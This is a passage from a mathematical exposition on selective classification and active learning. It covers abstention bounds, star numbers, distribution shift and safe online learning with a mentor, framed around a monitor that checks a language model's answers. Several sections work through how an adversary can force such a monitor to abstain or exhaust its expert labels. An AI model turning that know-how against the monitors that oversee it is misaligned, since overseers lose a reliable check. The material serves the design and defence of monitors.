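Since every surviving rule is now in $B(r_m)$, the disagreement region has probability at most $\theta \cdot r_m$. The value of $\theta$ depends on $P$ and the true rule, and it could be much larger for another distribution.

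The last step treats the probability of the disagreement region as the chance that CAL requests the next label, which is correct only if the next input also comes from $P$. This chance falls roughly as $1/m$, so the expected number of requests grows only as a power of $\log m$.

Put together, these steps give the bound that Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, quote from earlier work. To reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, CAL needs a number of labels of order

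$$\theta(\varepsilon)\cdot d\cdot \mathrm{polylog}\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon\delta}\right),$$

where "polylog" stands for some fixed power of the logarithm. A learner that receives labels for random inputs needs at least about $d/\varepsilon$ of them. If the target error falls from 1% to 0.01%, that number rises a hundredfold, whereas $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ only doubles. CAL can therefore save a great many labels when $\theta$ is small, but if $\theta(\varepsilon)$ is close to its maximum of $1/\varepsilon$, the bound shows no saving at all.

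The bound can also be loose. For thresholds with $m=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, $r_m$ is about 3.5%, so CAL requests the next label with probability at most 7%. The true probability is about 0.2% on average.

### The same test for requesting and abstaining

El-Yaniv and Wiener's *perfect selective classification* requires a classifier to be right on every input it answers. The best strategy is the unanimity rule, which abstains exactly where CAL would request a label. If $V_n$ is the version space after $n$ labelled inputs, the rule's abstention rate and CAL's chance of requesting the next label both equal $P(\mathrm{DIS}(V_n))$. Hanneke uses this equality to turn his bounds for CAL into bounds on the best possible coverage. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) studies the same link when no candidate classifier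 is exactly right.

The monitor's designers can therefore estimate its abstention rate while still collecting labels. If CAL has requested labels for only three of the last thousand answers, the version space has hardly changed over those answers, and the finished monitor should abstain on roughly 0.3% of similar ones. If the deployment inputs come from a different distribution, the monitor is still correct whenever it doesn't abstain, but the past request rate no longer indicates how often it will abstain.

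The classifier can also stop learning after training, whereas the worst-case bounds require a correct label after every abstention. When the input distribution is fixed, the disagreement region of a finished classifier has a fixed probability, so its abstention rate stays the same without further labels, and more labels would only lower it.

### Leaving one input out

We derived the $2/(n+1)$ bound for thresholds by counting the inputs next to the gap. The same argument works for other classes if we count the points in the *version space compression set*, the smallest part of a labelled sample that leaves the same version space as the whole sample. In the example with labels at 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, this set consists of 0.35 and 0.60.

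Let one of $n+1$ independent draws from $P$ be the new input and the other $n$ be the trusted sample. If the unanimity rule abstains on the new input, that input must belong to the compression set of all $n+1$. Otherwise, the compression set would lie within the other $n$ inputs, and their labels alone would determine the label of the new one.

As before, any of the $n+1$ inputs is equally likely to be the new one, because independent draws from one distribution are *exchangeable* (every order of them is equally likely). If the compression set has $\hat n$ members on average, the chance that the new input is among them is $\hat n/(n+1)$, so

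$$\text{average abstention rate}\le\frac{\hat n}{n+1}.$$

A threshold sample has a compression set of at most two inputs, which gives the earlier bound of $2/(n+1)$, or 2% after 99 labels. If the new input comes from a different distribution, the draws are no longer exchangeable and the argument fails.

The same calculation bounds the expected number of abstentions when the learner keeps receiving labels. On input number $t$ it has seen $t-1$ labels, so it abstains with probability at most $2/t$, or 1 on the first input. Over $T$ inputs these probabilities add up to about $2\ln T$, which is about 14 abstentions in the first thousand inputs. In the first million it is about 28, whereas an adversary choosing the inputs could make the learner abstain on all of them.

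These figures are averages over samples, and an unlucky sample can leave a wider gap. The threshold rule abstains on at most 2% of inputs if at least one trusted input falls in the nearest 1% of inputs on each side of the true threshold. The chance that $n$ trusted inputs miss either side is at most $2\times 0.99^n$, which is below 5% once $n$ reaches 368. Guaranteeing this 2% bound with 95% confidence therefore takes nearly four times as many labels as guaranteeing it on average.

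Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014) showed in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* that the size of the compression set also determines CAL's label count up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. CAL must request at least as many labels as the set has members, because the labels it requests are enough to produce the version space by themselves. The disagreement coefficient predicts the label count less precisely, since it can differ from the size of the compression set by a factor of about the VC dimension.

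### The star number

The size of the compression set usually depends on the sample, and therefore on the distribution. To bound the abstention rate for every distribution at once, we need the set's largest possible size, which Hanneke and Yang proved is the *star number* of the class.

In a star, as in the result on the eluder dimension, each input has a rule that differs from a shared base rule on that input and on no other input in the set. The star number is the size of the largest star in the class, or infinity if stars can be arbitrarily large. For thresholds, the inputs 0.4 and 0.6 form a star around the base threshold 0.5, because a threshold of 0.35 changes only the label of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.65 changes only the label of 0.6. Among any three inputs, at least two are on the same side of the base threshold, and a threshold that changes the label of the farther one also changes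 the label of the nearer one. So no three inputs form a star, and the star number of thresholds is 2.

If the star number $s$ is finite, the compression set never has more than $s$ members, so the average abstention rate is at most $s/(n+1)$ for every distribution. Hanneke also gives a version that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$P(\mathrm{DIS}(V_n))\le\frac{1}{n}\left(21s+16\ln\frac{3}{\delta}\right).$$

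The constants in this formula are large. For thresholds, it requires almost 5,400 labels for the same 2% and 95%, compared with 368 by the direct calculation. But the formula applies to any class with a finite star number, and a direct calculation isn't always available.

If the star number is infinite, no bound of this kind exists. Suppose a class contains a star of 100,000 inputs, the distribution is uniform over those inputs, and the base rule is the true one. After 1,000 labels, at least 99,000 of the inputs have not appeared. For each unseen input, some rule in the class disagrees with the base rule only on that input, so it fits every label so far. The unanimity rule therefore abstains on at least 99% of inputs. An infinite star number means the class contains arbitrarily large stars, so for any number of labels, some distribution brings the abstention rate as close to 100% as we like.

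For a learner that must never be wrong, the table compares the number of abstentions an adversary can force and the abstention rate under a fixed input distribution.

| Class | Most abstentions on any sequence | Star number | Highest average abstention rate after 9,999 labels, by the bound $s/(n+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive input among 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 10.2% |
| Thresholds on a grid of 1,023 points | 1,023 | 2 | 0.02% |
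| All possible labellings of 10 inputs | 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 | unbounded | 2 | 0.02% |
| Intervals of width at least 0.1 | unbounded | 20 to 22 | 0.22% |
| Intervals of any width | unbounded | infinite | no bound |

The first two classes are equally hard against an adversary, but only the thresholds become easy under a fixed distribution. This matches the eluder dimension result. A finite limit on abstentions that holds for every sequence requires both the thresholds and the stars in a class to be limited in size, while under a fixed distribution only the stars need to be limited. To exploit thresholds, an adversary has to aim each input at the current gap, which random draws don't do, but a star causes abstentions even when the inputs are random.

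Other active learning algorithms can't avoid this obstacle. Hanneke and Yang proved that any such algorithm needs at least on the order of $\min(s, 1/\varepsilon)$ labels to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ under some distribution and true rule. When the star number is infinite, active learning can therefore save at most a logarithmic factor over random labelling in the worst case. They also found that the star number is the largest value, over distributions or samples, of several measures of difficulty from earlier papers, including the disagreement coefficient.

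### Intervals with few positive inputs

Intervals have a VC dimension of 2 but an infinite star number. Any list of inputs is a star for a base rule whose interval contains none of them, because for each input there is an interval narrow enough to contain it and no other input on the list.

For example, suppose inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the true interval runs from 0.500 to 0.501. About 90% of the time, a sample of 100 trusted inputs contains none from this interval, so every label is 0. Some very narrow interval around a new input, say 0.73, also contains none of the trusted inputs, so it fits the labels and classifies 0.73 as 1. Another narrow interval elsewhere fits too, but classifies 0.73 as 0. The same is true of any new input, so the unanimity rule abstains on all of them.

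The first positive input changes this completely. Suppose it is 0.5004. Every surviving interval must now contain 0.5004, and none can reach past the nearest trusted input on either side, so the rules disagree only between those two neighbours. From then on, the compression set has at most four members, namely the outermost positive inputs and the nearest negative ones beyond them. If the true interval contains a share $w$ of the inputs, the average abstention rate after $n$ labels is therefore at most

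$$(1-w)^n+\frac{4}{n+1}.$$

The first term is the chance that no positive input has appeared yet. With $w=0.001$, the bound is 94% after 100 labels, 37% after 1,000 and 0.04% after 10,000. For any true interval with a positive share, the rate eventually falls to zero. But no fixed number of labels is enough for all such intervals, because the interval could always be narrower. The disagreement coefficient also depends on $w$. For evenly spread inputs and a narrow interval, it is $1/w$, because a rule that labels only a single point elsewhere with 1 has an error rate of $w$.

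The guarantee for a classifier that always answers is much stronger here. By the formula for $r_m$, with 1,000 trusted inputs from any distribution, there is a 95% probability that every surviving interval has an error rate below 6%. But different intervals can be wrong on different inputs, and together those inputs can cover the whole input space. Hanneke showed that an infinite star number slows the guaranteed decline of the error rate only from order $1/n$ to order $\log n/n$. An infinite star number can, however, remove the unanimity rule's guarantee on abstentions altogether.

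*Impulse functions*, which label a single number 1 and every other number 0, are an even more extreme case. If inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of ever drawing the number labeled 1 is zero. Each label of 0 rules out only one more function, so the compression set is the entire sample and CAL requests every label. The unanimity rule abstains on every new input, however many labels it has seen, even though always answering 0 would be correct with probability 1.

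A lower limit on the frequency of positive inputs solves the problem if the learner can rule out smaller intervals in advance. For intervals of width at least $w$ within $[0, 1]$, the star number is only about $2/w$. Wiener and colleagues have a similar result for $k$-dimensional rectangles that contain at least a share $\lambda$ of the inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the compression set has at most $(8k/\lambda)\ln(8k/\delta)$ members, however large the sample. For $k=2$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is about 923.

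Their theorem also requires the dimensions to be statistically independent. It doesn't cover Blumer and colleagues' example of learning "medium build" from height and weight, because taller people tend to weigh more. The other condition would be hard to meet for a monitor that looks for a rare kind of false answer, since its designers may not know how rare such answers are.

### Linear classifiers under Gaussian inputs

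Linear classifiers also have an infinite star number in two or more dimensions, so any bound on their abstention rate must assume something about the distribution. For example, suppose the inputs lie in the plane and every trusted label is 0. A straight line can separate a new input from all the trusted ones exactly when the new input lies outside their convex hull, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The unanimity rule therefore outputs 0 inside the hull and abstains outside it, and the compression set consists of the hull's corners.

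In a Gaussian distribution, most inputs lie near the centre, so few points in a large sample are corners of its hull, and little probability lies outside it. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, every trusted input is a corner and every new input lies outside the hull. The unanimity rule then abstains on every new input, however many labels it has.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved a general bound for Gaussian inputs in 2010. It covers any true linear rule and any mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians whose coordinates vary independently within each component. In $k$ dimensions, with 95% probability, the compression set has at most

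$$c\,(\log m)^{k-1}$$

members after $m$ labels, where $c$ depends on $k$ and the number of Gaussians in the mixture. For fixed $k$, this grows so slowly that the abstention rate falls almost as fast as $1/m$. Wiener and colleagues used it to show that CAL can reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ with a number of labels that grows roughly like $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^k$. The best earlier bound had an exponent of order $k^2$.

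This bound is of little practical use beyond a few dimensions. With $k=10$ and a million labels, $(\ln m)^9$ is about 18 billion, but the compression set can't have more than a million members. A better proof could not remove the problem entirely, because El-Yaniv and Wiener also found distributions of this type for which the number of labels CAL requests grows at least like $(\log m)^{(k-1)/2}$.

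The dependence on dimension is much weaker if the boundary must pass through the origin and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere centred on the origin. The disagreement coefficient is then within a factor of four of $\pi\sqrt{k}$, or of $1/r_0$ if that is smaller. The same holds for a Gaussian centred on the origin and equally wide in every direction, because only an input's direction from the origin affects its label. For $k=10$ and a million labels, this coefficient and $r_m$ together give an abstention rate of at most about 1.6%, with 95% probability.

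These inputs lie on a sphere and the troublesome ones above lie on a circle, so the shape of the distribution does not fully explain the difference. A boundary through the centre always makes half of the inputs positive, but a boundary that can be anywhere may cut off a tiny cap of the sphere or miss the sphere entirely, so positive inputs can be as rare as in the interval example.

Results for broader families of distributions are weaker. According to Wiener and colleagues, if the inputs have a probability density, the disagreement coefficient of a linear classifier grows more slowly than $1/r_0$. The abstention rate therefore eventually falls to zero, but the result doesn't establish how soon. It also doesn't cover inputs on a circle in the plane, which have no density because all the probability lies on a curve with no area. If the density is also bounded, covers a bounded region and is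 continuous at some point on the true boundary in that region, the coefficient stays below a constant. That constant depends on the true boundary, which the learner doesn't know.

Allowing a small error rate can reduce abstentions further. In 2014 work that Hanneke describes, Zhang and Chaudhuri considered all rules within distance $r$ of the true one. They asked how rarely a classifier can abstain if its error rate must stay below a fixed fraction of $r$, whichever of those rules is true. For linear boundaries through the origin and a family of distributions that includes the evenly spread Gaussian, the classifier needs to abstain at a rate of at most a constant times $r$. The constant doesn't grow with the dimension, whereas the unanimity rule's bound has the extra factor of $\sqrt{k}$. For impulse functions with evenly spread inputs, the classifier never needs to abstain, because it can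 always answer 0.

These savings depend on the distribution even more than the unanimity rule's abstention rate does. Hanneke shows that under the worst distribution, allowing such errors improves the bound by at most a constant factor. The errors are rare only among inputs drawn from $P$, so such a classifier's answers, unlike unanimous ones, are not guaranteed to be correct on every input.

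## What each guarantee still says after the inputs change

The unanimity rule guarantees that its answers are correct and that it does not abstain too often. In a realizable problem, its answers stay correct when the inputs change, but it may abstain more often than guaranteed. How much more often depends on how far the inputs move and on whether correct labels keep arriving after deployment.

### Correct answers on any input

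In a realizable problem, the true rule is always in the version space $V$, so a label on which all of $V$ agrees is correct. This proof does not depend on the input distribution, so it still holds if the input comes from a new source or if an adversary chose it after studying the classifier. It also holds if the trusted inputs are not a fair sample, for example because the monitor's experts picked only questions they found easy. A poor choice of trusted inputs leaves a larger version space and therefore more abstentions. If the true rule is not in the class, however, a unanimous answer can be wrong.

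*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to new input distributions and to attacks in which an adversary alters an existing input. In an attack, the reasoning applies unchanged if the correct label is that of the altered input. But if the user wants the label of the original input, agreement on the altered one is not enough.

Suppose the gap for a threshold runs from 0.35 to 0.60 and the classifier receives 0.70, which it labels 1. If the adversary can move inputs by less than 0.10, the original input was above 0.60, so its label was also 1. With a larger move, the original could have been inside the gap or below it. Balcan and colleagues call the distance from the input to the gap the reliability radius, which is 0.10 for an input of 0.70 and 0.01 for an input of 0.61. They prove that no reliable learner can guarantee a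 larger radius.

### The density ratio

Let $P$ be the trusted distribution and $Q$ the deployment distribution. The *density ratio* of an input is how many times likelier it is under $Q$ than under $P$. If this ratio is at most $L$ everywhere, every set of inputs is at most $L$ times as probable under $Q$ as under $P$. The disagreement region is one such set, so

$$Q(\mathrm{DIS}(V))\le L\cdot P(\mathrm{DIS}(V)).$$

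If the deployment distribution $Q$ gives every set of inputs at most $L$ times its original probability, the abstention rate grows by at most a factor of $L$. For a class with star number $s$, the average abstention rate under $Q$ after $n$ trusted labels is at most $Ls/(n+1)$. The factor of $L$ holds for each version space separately, so an adversary could choose $Q$ after seeing the trusted labels, as long as $Q$ stays within the same limit.

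In the threshold example, suppose the trusted inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true threshold is 0.40. With 99 trusted labels, the gap is at most 0.02 wide on average. Suppose it runs from 0.385 to 0.405 in one sample. If the deployment inputs are spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.45, the density ratio is 10 and the abstention rate is 0.02/0.10 = 20%. If they all fall inside the gap, the rate is 100%.

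The table compares the unanimity rule with a classifier that always answers and whose threshold is 0.395, the middle of the gap. That classifier is wrong on inputs from 0.395 up to 0.400.

| Range of deployment inputs | Density ratio | Abstentions, unanimity rule | Errors, unanimity rule | Errors, always answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (no shift) | 1 | 2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 10 | 20% | 0% | 5% |
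| 0.385 to 0.405 | 50 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.395 to 0.400 | 200 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.90 to 1 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row the ratio is 10, yet abstentions disappear because the inputs have moved away from the gap. The ratio is only an upper limit on how much the abstention rate can grow. Balcan and colleagues get a closer estimate from a disagreement coefficient that uses both distributions. This coefficient is the probability under $Q$ of the region where rules with an error rate of at most $r$ under $P$ disagree, divided by $r$. For thresholds, it is at most 2 without a shift and at most 20 with a density ratio of 10. They also bound it for linear classifiers when both distributions are log-concave, a family that includes Gaussians.

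Additional trusted labels can make up for a shift of known size. To bring the average abstention rate on inputs between 0.35 and 0.45 back down to 2%, the designers need 999 labels from the original source, because 10 × 2/1,000 = 2%. If they can collect labels from the new range, they need only 99.

No number of trusted labels helps if the deployment inputs come from a region that the trusted distribution never reaches. Suppose the true threshold is 0.50 and all trusted inputs fall below 0.30 or above 0.70. Even after a million labels, the gap still contains everything between 0.30 and 0.70, so the unanimity rule abstains on every input in that range. Its abstention rate on new trusted inputs falls towards zero, so testing it on those inputs does not reveal the problem. The monitor would have this problem if its trusted inputs included no long technical arguments.

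Density ratios also grow quickly with the number of attributes. If inputs have 20 independent attributes, and the shift makes one value of each attribute 1.5 times as likely, an input with all 20 of those values becomes about 3,300 times as likely. With $L$ that large, the bound is useful only if the original abstention rate was below 0.03%.

$L$ depends on the deployment inputs, so it cannot be determined from trusted labels alone. Some learners receive unlabelled deployment inputs before they have to answer, as in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021).

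### Errors grow by the same factor

The inputs that a classifier gets wrong also form a set, so the error rate of a classifier that always answers grows by at most a factor of $L$. This bound covers more classes than the one for abstentions. For example, with 1,000 trusted inputs, every surviving interval probably has an error rate below 6%, so with a density ratio of 10 the rate stays below 60%. The unanimity rule has no such bound on abstentions for intervals, because their star number is infinite. If a classifier accepts a few errors to abstain less, both rates may grow by a factor of $L$.

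In the second row of the table, one classifier abstains on 20% of inputs, and the other always answers and errs on 5%. If an error is no worse than an abstention, always answering is clearly better. But the monitor's operators can count abstentions without labels, so when the rate rises from 2% to 20%, they can tell that the inputs have changed. They would discover the errors only by checking answers.

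### Frozen labels and continuing labels

All the rates above assume that the set of trusted labels is frozen at deployment, which lets an adversary repeat one disputed input forever.

Suppose instead that an expert supplies the correct label after each abstention, and that deployment inputs are independent draws from $Q$. As with CAL, the learner ends up with the same version space as if it had received every deployment label. For thresholds, the earlier bound of about 14 expected abstentions in the first thousand inputs therefore applies to the deployment inputs, even if $Q$ lies entirely inside the original gap. The density ratio doesn't appear in this bound because the learner is in effect collecting a new trusted set from $Q$.

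If labels keep arriving, the KWIK bound also limits the number of abstentions when an adversary picks every input, but reaching that limit can take more labels than the experts can supply. Suppose the monitor rounds its scores to four decimal places and the trusted labels have left a gap from 0.3850 to 0.4050, with 199 possible scores inside it. An adversary who knows that the true threshold is 0.4000 can work inwards from both ends, one score at a time, so that each label settles only one score. The learner then abstains 199 times before it identifies the threshold. If the experts could choose the scores, they could halve the gap each time and finish after eight labels.

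If the experts can check only 150 answers, 49 scores are still in dispute when they stop. The adversary can then keep sending answers with those scores, and the monitor will abstain on all of them, still without making any errors.

Here the adversary's inputs narrow the gap for other users, but in other classes they can use up the labels without helping anyone. For example, in the class where exactly one of 1,024 inputs is positive, ordinary users might send only 24 of the inputs, including the positive one. Without an adversary, 24 labels would be enough for the learner to answer everything these users send later. But an adversary who arrives first can send the other 1,000 inputs, and the learner will abstain on each. If the experts can supply only 1,000 labels, those labels will show only that the positive input is among the remaining 24, so the learner will abstain on everything that ordinary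 users send.

Mistake bounds also require labels to keep arriving. Without new labels, the halving algorithm removes no rules, so an adversary can repeat the same input and get the same wrong answer every time. Running out of labels therefore harms a learner that always answers more than one that can abstain.

### Inputs with a bounded density

*Smoothed analysis* is a middle ground between drawing inputs from a fixed distribution and letting an adversary choose every input freely. Spielman and Teng introduced it, and it is best known for explaining why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on a few rare inputs. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) applies it to online learning. At each step, an adversary who can see all earlier inputs and predictions picks a distribution, and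 the next input is drawn at random from it. The density of that distribution may be at most $1/\sigma$ times the uniform density.

*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) says its results in this setting also hold if any other known distribution replaces the uniform one. If the replacement is the trusted distribution, $1/\sigma$ is the density ratio $L$, but the adversary may choose a new $Q$ for every input.

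With $\sigma=0.1$ and uniform trusted inputs, the adversary can concentrate its inputs on any tenth of the interval, but it can't repeat one exact number. At most 20% of its inputs land in a gap covering 2% of the interval, so a unanimity rule with frozen labels abstains on at most 20% of inputs on average.

If labels arrive after abstentions, a short calculation limits the total over $T$ inputs. Let $w$ be the width of the gap at the start, and pick a small number $b$. At most $w/b$ labels can narrow the gap by $b$ or more. A label that narrows it by less must belong to an input within $b$ of one end of the gap, and each draw lands there with probability at most $2b/\sigma$. The expected number of abstentions is therefore at most $w/b+2bT/\sigma$. The best choice of $b$ makes this

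$$2\sqrt{\frac{2wT}{\sigma}}.$$

For $w=0.02$, $\sigma=0.1$ and a million inputs, this is about 1,265 abstentions. An adversary can force about half that many by aiming at narrow strips just inside the ends of the gap. A fixed distribution causes at most about 28 abstentions, while an adversary who can choose inputs freely can cause a million.

A learner that always answers does much better against the same adversary if it receives every label. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that its expected mistakes can be of order $d\log T+1/\sigma$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. They replace the class with a finite list of rules, such that every rule in the class disagrees with some rule on the list on at most a share $1/T$ of uniform inputs. A smoothed adversary can raise this share to at most $1/(\sigma T)$, so one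 rule on the list makes at most $1/\sigma$ mistakes on average over the whole run. The list has at most $(41T)^d$ rules, and a weighted vote among them makes at most

$$1.58\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}+d\ln(41T)\right)$$

mistakes on average. For thresholds with $\sigma=0.1$ and a million inputs, this is about 44. Starting with no trusted labels, the bound for the unanimity rule is about 8,900 abstentions.

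Haghtalab and colleagues bound the *regret*, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class, without assuming that the class contains the true rule. Over long runs, their bound is of order $\sqrt{Td\ln(1/\sigma)}$ up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound. The regret again depends on the VC dimension, whereas the Littlestone dimension determines it when the adversary chooses inputs freely. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020), work from 2011 had already shown that regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is possible for thresholds against smoothed adversaries.

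An adaptive adversary is difficult to analyse because its inputs depend on each other and on the learner. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this by showing that, with high probability, the adversary's $T$ inputs are a subset of about $T/\sigma$ independent uniform draws, up to logarithmic factors. If only a few of these draws land in a small region, only a few of the adversary's inputs can land there.

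For the monitor, smoothness would mean that no type of answer can become more than $1/\sigma$ times as common as it was in the reference distribution. This is plausible if the users or their questions change gradually, but not if someone can find one disputed answer and submit it repeatedly.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A bound of 44 mistakes in a million inputs is of little use if the first mistake is fatal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that must avoid irreparable mistakes while it learns. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or abstains by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do.

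The agent never observes the probability that an action will avoid catastrophe at a given step. The product of these probabilities over all steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret here is the mentor's chance of doing so minus the agent's. As the number of steps $T$ grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor should fall to zero. This is much stricter than the usual aim in online learning, where only the average regret per step has to fall to zero.

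To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. Under this assumption, if the agent copies what the mentor did on another input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs.

Even with this assumption, the problem has no general solution. If the share of steps on which an agent asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The proof divides this interval into sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, while the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle and is zero at the edges. Learning which action is safe in one section gives no information about the others.

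Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly on about 450,000 steps. If the constant in the assumption is 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025%. The agent then has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of completing the run, while the mentor is certain to complete it.

The class of possible mentor policies in this proof has a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows with $T$. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. If the known class has finite Littlestone dimension, the agent can succeed even when an adversary chooses the inputs freely.

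The algorithm has two components. The first, Hedge, is a standard method that weights a finite list of policies and uses the weights to pick one at random. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently from the mentor. The second component checks whether the input is familiar by looking, before the agent acts, for a nearby earlier input on which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor.

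The familiarity check limits the loss from each mistake, for inputs from any source. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, but this limit requires smooth inputs or a finite Littlestone dimension. The regret is at most the number of mistakes times the loss from each.

The follow-up by Plaut and colleagues gives a more general proof and different rates. The table shows how both sets of bounds grow with $T$ for $n$-dimensional inputs, leaving out logarithms and factors that don't depend on $T$.

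| | Regret, 2024 | Queries, 2024 | Regret, 2025 | Queries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ dimensions | $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ | $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| 1 dimension | $T^{-1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| 10 dimensions | $T^{-1/21}$ | $T^{41/42}$ | $T^{-1/22}$ | $T^{21/22}$ |

The newer bound allows fewer queries, but its regret falls slightly more slowly. Both bounds are weak in high dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the newer regret bound takes about four million times as many steps. Much of the difficulty arises because the agent starts with no trusted labels and has to cover the space with queries. The follow-up suggests that an initial set of examples could improve the bounds significantly.

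Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so neither condition covers them when an adversary picks the inputs. Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for this case. It divides the line into short segments, asks the mentor once in each segment, and repeats the mentor's action there. After a segment receives many inputs, the algorithm splits it in two and asks again where necessary. With a million inputs between 0 and 1 and a constant of 1, one choice of segment length gives at most about 158,000 queries and a regret of at most 0.4%.

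On the same inputs, an adversary could make the unanimity rule abstain a million times. The new algorithm avoids this because it is allowed to make errors close to the threshold, where they count as minor under local generalization. That may suit a robot choosing how hard to brake, but it wouldn't suit the monitor if a proof with one small flaw is just as harmful as a completely wrong one. It is still unknown whether every class with finite VC dimension allows a similar result when an adversary chooses the inputs.

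Without local generalization, smooth inputs and a small VC dimension are not enough for an agent to avoid fatal mistakes while its share of queries falls to zero. Plaut and colleagues show this for intervals with evenly spread inputs, where any mismatch with the mentor is fatal. The mentor's interval can be so narrow that the agent probably never asks about an input inside it, yet long runs will almost certainly include such inputs. The agent is then nearly certain to make a fatal mistake. An agent following the unanimity rule would avoid the mistake, but only by asking every time until it found the interval.

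The 2024 paper compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. In the follow-up, each action can affect the next input, as in the path-finding example from KWIK learning, and some actions permanently cut off parts of the environment. The agent's total reward must come close to what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Trying actions with uncertain outcomes, as Rmax does, is dangerous when one wrong action can do permanent damage. Earlier guarantees that allowed for such damage and relied on outside help assumed finitely many situations, so the agent could eventually ask about each one.

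The same algorithm works unchanged in this setting. Because the agent never observes the risks, its guarantee holds for every possible pattern of risks at once. Plaut and colleagues therefore define "catastrophe" as the next input falling outside some chosen set. Whichever set they choose, the agent must avoid this catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does, so the distribution of its inputs stays close to the mentor's. Its total loss of reward is at most about $T$ times the regret bound in the table, so its average loss per step goes to zero.

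The algorithm relies on exact distances between inputs, measured in a way that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem.

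## Abstaining with the unlabelled deployment inputs in hand

The agent that Plaut and colleagues study has to decide whether an input is familiar as soon as it arrives. A classifier that receives its deployment inputs in a batch can look at all of them before it labels any. The monitor could collect a day's answers from the language model and then decide which ones to label. An unlabelled batch shows where the deployment inputs are, and therefore which disagreements between the surviving candidate rules matter, although it doesn't eliminate any of those rules.

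### Two promises about two distributions

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced *PQ learning*, named after the trusted distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$. The learner receives $n$ labelled inputs from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It then outputs a rule and a set of inputs on which to abstain. For every $P$, every $Q$ and every true rule in the class, it must satisfy

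$$\Pr_{P}[\text{abstain}]+\Pr_{Q}[\text{answer wrongly}]\le\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The second term is a share of all deployment inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains.

A PQ learner is guaranteed to give few wrong answers on deployment inputs and to abstain on few inputs like the trusted ones. The guarantee does not directly limit abstentions on deployment inputs. The learner may also give some wrong answers, which the unanimity rule never does in a realizable problem. But PQ learning is possible for every class of finite VC dimension, including intervals, for which the unanimity rule may abstain on every input even when $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

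### Searching for a rule that disagrees

Rejectron, the algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, first fits any rule $h$ to the trusted labels. It then searches the class for a second rule that also fits those labels but disagrees with $h$ on as many deployment inputs as possible. If the two disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the classifier will abstain wherever they disagree. Rejectron repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no rule in the class that fits the labels disagrees with $h$ there on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

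Any procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on a labelled data set can carry out the search. The data set contains each trusted input $n+1$ times with its correct label, and each remaining deployment input once with the opposite of $h$'s label. Getting one trusted input wrong adds $n+1$ errors, which is more than getting all $n$ deployment inputs wrong. The rule with the fewest errors therefore fits every trusted label and, subject to that, disagrees with $h$ on as many of the remaining deployment inputs as possible.

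Suppose the class is intervals, and all 1,000 trusted inputs are labelled 0. Every surviving interval then fits inside a gap between neighbouring trusted inputs. The deployment batch also has 1,000 inputs, of which 100 fall in a single gap. Twenty other gaps contain five each, and none of the remaining gaps contains more than four. Let $h$ give 0 everywhere, and let $\varepsilon$ be 1%, or ten inputs.

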